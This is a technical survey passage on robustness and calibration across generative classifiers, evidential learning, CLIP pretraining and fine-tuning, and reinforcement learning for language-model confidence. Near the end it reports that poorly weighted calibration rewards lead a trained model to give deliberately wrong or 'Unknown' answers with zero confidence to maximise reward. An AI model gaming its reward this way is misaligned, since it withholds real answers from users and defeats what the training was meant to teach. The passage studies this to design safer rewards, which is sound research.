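A density that is poor at detecting anomalies can still help with classification, which only requires comparing how likely the same image is under different classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained diffusion models to remove noise from images, given each image's class. To classify a photo, they added noise to it, had the model predict the noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error. For text, they put a class marker before each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that follow.

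The comparison covers these models, ERM and three specialised methods on five datasets. All networks were trained from random weights without group labels, and their settings were chosen by in-distribution validation accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns give accuracy on a new hospital for tissue slides and on the worst group for the other datasets. For satellite images, the test data also come from later years.

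| | ERM, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | Best specialised method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

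The generative classifier did best under shift on all five. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, it lies on the same trend line as the ordinary networks, so its gain under shift is about what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. On CelebA and the comments, it lies above the line and so has effective robustness. But it beats simple class balancing by only half a point on CelebA, and it loses almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy on the comments. Its 79.4% on Waterbirds is also below the 86% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO, though they had group labels and a different training setup.

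The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the comments data, where they trained one architecture with three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network learned p(y | x), 35.4% when it also learned p(x), and 61.4% when it learned p(x | y). Learning about the inputs was therefore not enough to improve accuracy unless the network learned how they depend on the class.

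The proposed explanation is that once an ordinary network can classify most birds by their background, its loss on those photos is close to zero, and the resulting gradient is too small to teach it much about the bird, whereas a generative model still has to account for the whole photo and so keeps learning from every example.

Li and colleagues showed in a small simulation that generative training doesn't always help. Their data had one core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier, which fits a normal distribution to each class, put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. But when the core feature was made four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression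 on both ordinary and shifted data.

Results on ImageNet are mixed too. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that, on sketches, a diffusion classifier beat every ordinary classifier it tested except one large vision transformer. In *CNS-Bench*, which adds snow or a cartoon style to images, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one with self-supervised pretraining. That test used only a small subset of the benchmark because diffusion classifiers need so much compute.

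Computation is generally a serious obstacle for diffusion classifiers, because they have to run several times for every class. The classifier proposed in the 2025 ImageNet comparison instead generates images piece by piece. On 100 ImageNet classes, it needed 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and lost less than one point of accuracy.

These comparisons provide little information about calibration, and *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) notes the same gap in earlier work on text. Calibration is worth checking because a generative text classifier adds up log-probabilities over all the words, so small errors can accumulate. If it overestimates each word's log-probability under one class by 0.01, the odds for that class are too high by a factor of e³, or about 20, on a 300-word comment.

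### Evidential objectives

A softmax output of 0.5 for melanoma is ambiguous. The lesion may be of a type that turns out to be melanoma half the time, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Evidential objectives try to separate these cases by training the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet.

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of the K classes. The Dirichlet parameters, the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty u are then

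$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With no evidence, every class has the same probability and u is 1. Here are three photos that the skin-lesion network might receive:

| Photo | Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty u | Spread of melanoma probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 94, 2, 1 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.03 | ±0.02 |
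| Familiar but ambiguous lesion | 49, 24, 24 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.03 | ±0.05 |
| Unfamiliar image | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | ±0.22 |

The last two have the same probabilities, so softmax confidence would be the same for both, but their total evidence is 97 and 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the melanoma probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

A common training loss is

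$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln \pi_y] + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy over the possible probabilities π, which rewards evidence for the correct class. The second is a regulariser that pulls the output towards no evidence. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) introduced prior networks, which use outlier data for the same purpose. They learn to output concentrated distributions on training images and flat ones on outliers, much as outlier exposure does with ordinary probabilities.

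#### Is the evidence real?

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a network learns if it minimises this loss perfectly. If η_k is the true probability of class k for an input, the best output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every input from the training distribution. The ambiguous lesion and the typical melanoma therefore get the same uncertainty, which is 3/103, or 0.03, when λ = 0.01 and 3/13, or 0.23, when λ = 0.1. The researcher in effect chooses the uncertainty by choosing λ, and more training data would not reduce it.

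This is a serious objection because uncertainty about an unfamiliar input should shrink as the network sees more examples like it. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy rose, but the uncertainty meant to reflect missing knowledge hardly changed. The theorem covers many evidential losses but not all, and it applies only to inputs like the training data. If training includes no outliers, the loss sets no target for anomalies, so whether the network assigns them low evidence depends on how it happens to generalise.

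Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are really energy-based anomaly detectors, with total evidence serving as the energy. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ, which raises the evidence target for ordinary images, improved detection throughout the range they tested. This makes sense if the higher target widens the gap in evidence between ordinary images and anomalies.

Defenders of evidential learning can accept the theorem and still use the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which trains an evidential model of how people click on search results, concedes that the loss does not teach the right amount of uncertainty. It still treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty when combined with entropy regularisation and early stopping. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) grounds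 the method in subjective logic, a formal system that can explicitly express "I don't know". This gives the evidence a meaning, but the loss still determines the values the network learns.

Shen and colleagues criticise evidential methods, but their own results support the more modest defence. They propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The uncertainty then comes from real disagreement between networks, so it should fall as the data grow, and their experiments confirmed this. Their method was also among the best on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, though, a standard evidential method detected house numbers better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 96.9% against 94.6%, and did almost equally well on clothes and Tiny ImageNet. It also scored higher on distorted CIFAR-10 images,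 with 98.2% against 95.2%, but those still show known classes, so rejecting them is not clearly an advantage.

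## Contrastive and image-text pretraining

Contrastive objectives train a network to place matching inputs close together and mismatched ones far apart. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example, was trained this way on 400 million images and their captions. It loses much less accuracy under many distribution shifts than classifiers trained on ImageNet. In controlled experiments, most of this advantage came from the variety of CLIP's training images, and the objective contributed less. The objective matters more during fine-tuning for a particular task, which often makes the model less accurate on shifted data and more overconfident.

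### Three forms of the contrastive loss

A contrastive loss compares the examples in a batch. The network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and the similarity s of two embeddings is their dot product divided by a constant τ. In the basic form, which needs no labels, i and i′ are two altered copies of the same image, such as different crops:

$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii'}}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{s_{ia}}}$$

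The sum runs over every other embedding in the batch, so the loss pushes two different melanoma photos apart. The supervised form uses class labels to avoid this. It pulls image i towards the whole set P(i) of other images with the same label:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{s_{ia}}}$$

The image-text form has one network for images and another for captions. With n pairs in the batch, s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and the loss is

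$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for picking the right caption for each image, and the second is the cross-entropy for picking the right image for each caption. Suppose a batch contains three skin photos with these similarities to the captions:

| | "melanoma" | "ordinary mole" | "carcinoma" |
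|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma photo | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Mole photo | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| Carcinoma photo | 2 | 0 | **1** |

Training raises the bold numbers and lowers the others. The carcinoma photo gets the largest correction, because softmax gives its own caption a probability of only 0.24, compared with 0.67 for "melanoma" and 0.09 for "ordinary mole". The first term therefore pulls the photo towards "carcinoma" with a strength of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, and pushes it away from "melanoma" with a strength of 0.67 and from "ordinary mole" with a strength of 0.09. If two photos in the batch had the same caption, the loss would still penalize each photo's match with the other's caption.

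Zero-shot classification assigns a photo to a class without further training. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a melanoma", and uses the photo's similarities to these captions as logits.

### Is it the objective or the data?

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in its loss, its use of language and its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated these factors. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos from Flickr. They trained some networks on these photos with the captions and the contrastive loss, and others on the same photos with class labels and an ordinary classification loss. On most natural shifts, both kinds of network had about the same relationship between standard and shifted accuracy, so the captions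 and the contrastive loss added no effective robustness (shifted accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts).

For a second test, they used 15 million other Flickr photos, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a version of the basic contrastive loss, then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on the 1.7 million photos whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP training. Contrastive pretraining on ImageNet's own images gave little or no effective robustness.

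These results show that a full language model is unnecessary and that a contrastive loss is not enough. They don't show whether a contrastive loss helps a network benefit from varied images, because the network in the second test was also first trained with a contrastive loss. A classifier trained from scratch on the 1.7 million photos was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

#### Which part of the data matters

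Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much CLIP owes to having seen drawings and paintings during training. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photos from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. With these classifiers, they extracted 57 million natural photos and 16 million renditions from a public web collection. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three datasets of equal size:

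| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural photos (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photos only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half. The ratio between the first and third models hardly changed across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so more photos of the same kind would probably not close the gap. However, the model trained only on natural photos was as robust as the others to shifts between kinds of natural photo. Exposure to renditions therefore explains CLIP's accuracy on sketches but not its robustness to new viewpoints and backgrounds.

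Training on some image styles can also improve accuracy on others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the mix of styles in the training set while keeping its size roughly constant. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on natural photos. It rose to 30.1% when the training set also included clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches, and to 44.3% when it included sketches of the tested classes.

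Adding sketches of only some classes slightly lowered accuracy on the remaining classes, to 28.1%, compared with adding no sketches, when the sketched classes were also possible answers in the test. The network may have learned that a sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When the added sketches showed classes outside the test's list, accuracy was 36.9%.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. More varied styles made these classifiers more robust too, but CLIP was consistently more robust, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that only the data matter. Kempf and colleagues suggest that rich captions explain the difference, since a caption can describe much more than the class. If so, the advantage comes from the supervision rather than the form of the loss.

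The training objective also appears to matter without captions. *CNS-Bench* found that, with the same network and training images, self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning produced more robust models than supervised training alone. Only one of its three self-supervised methods was contrastive, so the benefit is not specific to contrastive losses.

### Calibration without further training

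Zero-shot CLIP's reputation for good calibration holds for models trained on some datasets but not others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models and 44 fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The models trained on OpenAI's data were well calibrated, but those trained on a public set of 80 million images were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Two models with the same architecture, trained on different web collections, had ECEs of 17% and 3% on shifted data.

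Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on half of the ImageNet validation set, removed most of this difference and brought the two models' calibration errors to 6% and 4%. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other groups on both standard and shifted test sets. On a set of photos chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies them, scaling reduced CLIP's calibration error but not that of other models.

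Someone using a model zero-shot may have no labelled data for fitting a temperature. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that the best temperature hardly depended on caption wording or the test dataset. It was about 1.55 for one combination of architecture and pretraining data and 1.35 for another. One can therefore fit a temperature once per model and reuse it on new tasks. Using labels from the task itself to fit the temperature still gave significantly better calibration.

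Zero-shot CLIP's calibration varies widely between tasks. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% over ten datasets, with individual results ranging from 1.6% on everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images.

Even a small adjustment can disturb this calibration. Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns only the vectors that stand in for the words around the class name. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that one such method, CoOp, raised average ECE from 4.4% to 12.6% on classes absent from the tuning data. Tu and colleagues found that CoOp kept CLIP well calibrated, but they both tuned and tested it on ImageNet's classes. If classes will be added later, it therefore makes sense to check calibration on classes left out of the tuning.

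### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning the whole image network usually uses cross-entropy on class labels. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on all the test sets, with few exceptions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that fine-tuned foundation models are better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, because Tu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

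The choice of loss affects which image features a network relies on. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet with two losses and tested it on images with conflicting shape and texture. Before fine-tuning, 47% of its correct decisions followed shape. Cross-entropy lowered this to 35%, while the contrastive loss kept it at 45%. Since both losses were used with the same training images, the drop in shape bias came from the training method rather than from ImageNet itself.

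The effect on anomaly rejection was less uniform. Some models fine-tuned on ImageNet were worse at rejecting anomalies than zero-shot CLIP. Models first fine-tuned on a larger set of about 12,000 classes did better, even though their ImageNet accuracy was hardly higher. Some of the extra classes may resemble the test anomalies, which would help these models in the same way outlier exposure does.

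*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet. The table shows results in percent, averaged over three runs. "Hard photos" are those that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. Shifted accuracy is the average over four test sets, and shifted ECE covers those four and one more.

| | ImageNet | Renditions | Hard photos | Average shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
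|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 59.5 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8 | 68.5 | 39.2 | 57.1 | – |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 70.4 | 46.3 | 59.4 | 14.7 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 71.3 | 48.5 | 60.6 | 18.4 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 62.4 | – |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 77.7 | 51.6 | 64.0 | 7.9 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 79.3 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 7.3 |

Plain fine-tuning gained over 14 points on ImageNet but lost 9 on renditions and 11 on hard photos. LP-FT first trains a new classification layer on frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network, so that a randomly initialized layer does not distort the features.

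#### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT combines the network before and after fine-tuning by averaging their weights:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The aim is to keep both the original model's accuracy under shift and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the task. The result is a single network, so unlike an ensemble it takes no extra compute to run. Picking α on the shifted test set would be oracle selection, so fixing a value such as 0.5 in advance is safer. Model Stock also averages weights, and it had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table and better accuracy under shift than plain fine-tuning.

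#### Keeping the contrastive loss

FLYP turns each label into a caption and continues training with the image-text loss. It was more accurate under shift than plain fine-tuning but poorly calibrated. Tu and colleagues also found that it increased calibration error and stayed overconfident after temperature scaling. LP-FT and WiSE-FT increased calibration error slightly, but temperature scaling corrected this. However, the ranking of the methods before scaling depends on the network. With two other CLIP networks in the TRACER comparison, FLYP had a much lower ECE under shift than LP-FT, for example 14.7% against 25.2% with the largest network.

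#### Adding a teacher

CaRot and TRACER add self-distillation to the contrastive loss. They penalise the network when its outputs move away from those of a teacher, whose weights are an average of the network's earlier weights. The teacher's probabilities work like softened labels that vary from image to image, which may be why both methods are better calibrated.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues analyse a simpler case, with linear networks and the original model as a fixed teacher. Fine-tuning then changes the model only in the directions that the fine-tuning images cover. If A₀ is the original solution in those directions and A* is the best one for the new task, training ends at

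$$A = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,A_0 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,A^*$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Plain fine-tuning has λ = 0 and replaces A₀ entirely, while λ = 1 ends halfway between the two. A fixed teacher therefore always costs some accuracy on the new task. CaRot's teacher follows the network closely, so the penalty fades as training converges. TRACER's teacher gives the most weight to the earliest and latest versions of the network, which keeps the penalty active for longer.

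The linear theory does not fully explain TRACER's results. It proves that the network eventually reaches A*, the same solution as plain fine-tuning. The benefit must therefore come from stopping after a finite number of steps, or from effects that a linear model leaves out.

TRACER's lead over CaRot is also modest, and its developers ran the comparison. With the largest network, the two methods had almost equal ECEs under distribution shift (7.3% and 7.4%), and CaRot was better calibrated on ImageNet itself. Small differences in accuracy may not be reliable, since the paper reports LP-FT's accuracy on renditions as 70.4% in one table and 72.8% in another. The comparison uses raw ECE, and Tu and colleagues tested neither method, so it is unclear how much of the two methods' calibration gain would remain after temperature scaling.

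### When no test domain is unseen

Pretrained weights can leak information about a test domain, and web-scale pretraining makes this worse because a web collection contains nearly every style. Removing copies of the test images does not solve this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images in one web dataset were renditions, even after researchers had removed close matches to the test images. A CLIP model that recognises sketches after fine-tuning on photographs may simply have retained what it learned from other sketches during pretraining.

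Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to measure how unfamiliar different test sets are by scoring 33 datasets on their distance from ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning. The score does not measure distance from CLIP's pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released. One part of the score measures how unusual the images are according to a model calibrated on ImageNet. The other measures how much probability CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when they are mixed with ImageNet's.

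The combined score had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, so results tended to be worse on more distant datasets. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name part alone but only −0.10 for the image part. The score seems to reflect new classes more than new visual styles, and a high score does not show that CLIP has never seen similar images.

To get closer to an unseen domain, Son and colleagues trained CLIP to forget the images in DomainNet. Accuracy on its sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. The method was imprecise, since accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%. They then fine-tuned this weakened model on ImageNet:

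| Accuracy after forgetting (%) | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.8 | 30.7 | 52.7 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 69.8 | 34.7 | 52.6 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning with extra captioned images | 70.6 | 38.5 | 57.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 72.9 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| CLIP-DCA, with the same extra images | 75.1 | 42.2 | 62.2 |

WiSE-FT still helped on sketches but did badly on renditions, which suggests that averaging with the original weights works less well when those weights contain less relevant knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because WiSE-FT used a new classification layer, while the other methods in the table kept CLIP's text network.

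Son and colleagues propose CLIP-DCA, which trains one output to recognise an image's style and penalises any correlation between this output and the one used for classification. It also trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. These images have no class labels, but they may have restored some of the familiarity with styles that the forgetting step removed. The fair comparison is therefore with contrastive fine-tuning that used the same extra images, which CLIP-DCA beat by 4.7 points on renditions and by 3.1 points on average over the 33 datasets.

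If a new fine-tuning objective does well on sketches when applied to CLIP, it may therefore be preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining rather than improving generalization to new styles. Testing generalization to a new style requires a model pretrained without that style, such as those that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on natural photos.

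## Reinforcement learning and confidence in language models

Language models first learn to predict text through ERM with a proper loss. Many then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which is neither ERM nor based on a proper loss. This training makes them more accurate but doesn't reward them for expressing doubt, so their stated confidence tends to stay near 100%. Adding a calibration term to the reward corrects much of this overconfidence on questions like those used in training. On new kinds of questions, a large calibration error usually remains, and in some experiments the extra term lowers accuracy.

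### Pretraining is empirical risk minimisation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining minimises the average cross-entropy over all N tokens of the training text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each position in the text is a classification example, with the earlier text as the input and the vocabulary as the classes. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss and the training set is huge, the next-token probabilities should be roughly calibrated.

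It is less obvious that whole answers should be calibrated too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this by sampling answers and comparing their meanings. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. On maths problems, they became underconfident if they reasoned step by step first. Further training could also break the calibration.

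That further training usually begins with instruction tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example requests and responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident with every tuning dataset tested, even though the loss is still cross-entropy. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error and hardly changed accuracy.

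### Three kinds of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to get a confidence from a language model:

- Token probabilities: one multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. Long responses get low scores, since 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give only 0.13. Some researchers average over the tokens of the final answer instead.
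- Repeated sampling: one asks the same question several times. If 7 of 10 answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times the computation, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.
- Stated confidence: the model writes a number, such as 80%, after its answer. This is cheap and easy to read, but the number is simply more generated text, and nothing in the pretraining loss ties it to the model's own accuracy.

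A language model can be calibrated by one of these measures and badly miscalibrated by another, so a claim about its calibration means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence it refers to.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. The reward r is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's mean m and standard deviation σ:

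$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" encourages guessing, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average.

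Reinforcement learning also pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose again that 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas, and a model answers "melanoma" with probability π and "mole" otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π), which is highest at π = 1, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at π = 0.7. *SanSi* (2026) describes such a reward as training the answer and not the probability. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward, so stating 99% every time carries no penalty.

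A policy can earn the highest possible expected reward while spreading its probability over several correct responses, so Ma and colleagues go too far in arguing that such a policy must put all its probability on one. They did, however, measure a rise in confidence when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its average confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

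Even so, ECE often falls during this training. If confidence is always close to 1, ECE is roughly the error rate, which falls as the model improves. Across five sets of maths problems, Ma and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 31.1% to 24.8%. They report that a separate measure of overconfidence rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. That measure can't exceed ECE under their formula, so they must have computed one of the two differently. The harm to calibration is easier to see on new tasks, where accuracy doesn't rise and offset it.

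### One model trained in three ways

In July 2026, Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared reinforcement learning with two alternatives. They started each time from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the same mixture of maths problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning minimised cross-entropy on worked solutions by a larger teacher model, keeping only solutions with a correct final answer.
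- Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0.
- On-policy distillation had the model write its own solutions, then trained its token probabilities to match the teacher's at every step.

They measured confidence from the k most likely next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }k} \ln p(v)$$

With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, so a higher score means a more concentrated prediction. Because the score isn't a probability, the study tests how well it ranks problems and solutions instead of computing ECE.

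The first two rows of the table show how well the model's confidence in its first token predicts whether it will solve a problem, measured by AUROC. The last two rows show the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers to each problem, counting either all the answers or only the most confident tenth.

| | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before reasoning, average of four test sets | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
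| AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote, all answers (%) | 46.2 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Majority vote, most confident 10% (%) | 46.4 | 54.4 | 62.8 | 53.5 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning had the confidence that least predicted a problem's difficulty before reasoning, but after reasoning their confidence was the best predictor of correctness. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at the start, and diverged once the model had settled on an approach. In distilled models, confidence was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones towards the end, so keeping the most confident answers lowered accuracy.

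Li and colleagues conclude that the model trained by reinforcement learning can't reliably tell hard problems from easy ones before it starts. However, its AUROC of 0.32 does indicate some signal, since reversing the score would give 0.68, better than distillation's 0.64. But someone would have to know in advance that the score needs reversing, and on one of the four test sets the AUROC was 0.46, close to chance.

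Li and colleagues stopped solutions during the reasoning if confidence dropped too low, leaving only 30% of the tokens. This helped most with supervised fine-tuning, where it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 26.5% with distillation and from 21.6% to 22.9% with reinforcement learning.

Using the same model and problems makes this a better comparison than most, but the methods differ in more than their objective. Two of them learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while reinforcement learning received only one right-or-wrong signal per solution. MATH500 is the safest basis for conclusions because it has 500 problems, while the AIME sets have 30 each.

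### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR, which has the model state a confidence q and subtracts the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

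$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, but only 0.27 if it states 0.9. An answer with a 30% chance would earn at most 0.09 on average. The model thus does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is.

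Replacing the Brier score with another proper loss can break this. With a log score, the reward is 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a calibrated model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

If the reward is correctness minus log loss, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, has a reward of 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

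Damani and colleagues compared training with the Brier score and the log score on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 2%. With the log score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. On real questions from HotpotQA, though, the log-score model did not collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-score model.

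In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the problem on real questions. They trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model on several rewards. With a weight of 2 on the Brier score, the expected reward of a calibrated answer is p(2p − 1), where p is the chance that the answer is correct. This is negative for any p between 0 and one half. A weight of 1 is the largest for which an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

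| Accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where a calibrated answer receives the least reward. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. On another maths dataset, where the model got about 95% of the easy problems right, the same rewards did little harm. A reward can therefore be unsafe even if it does little harm on one dataset.

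The Brier reward can also be read as preparation for users with different tolerances for error. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its confidence is at least t, and scores each given answer as a − t and each abstention as 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that adding up this score over all thresholds and doubling it gives exactly the RLCR reward:

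$$2\int_0^q (a-t)\,dt = 2aq - q^2 = a - (q-a)^2$$

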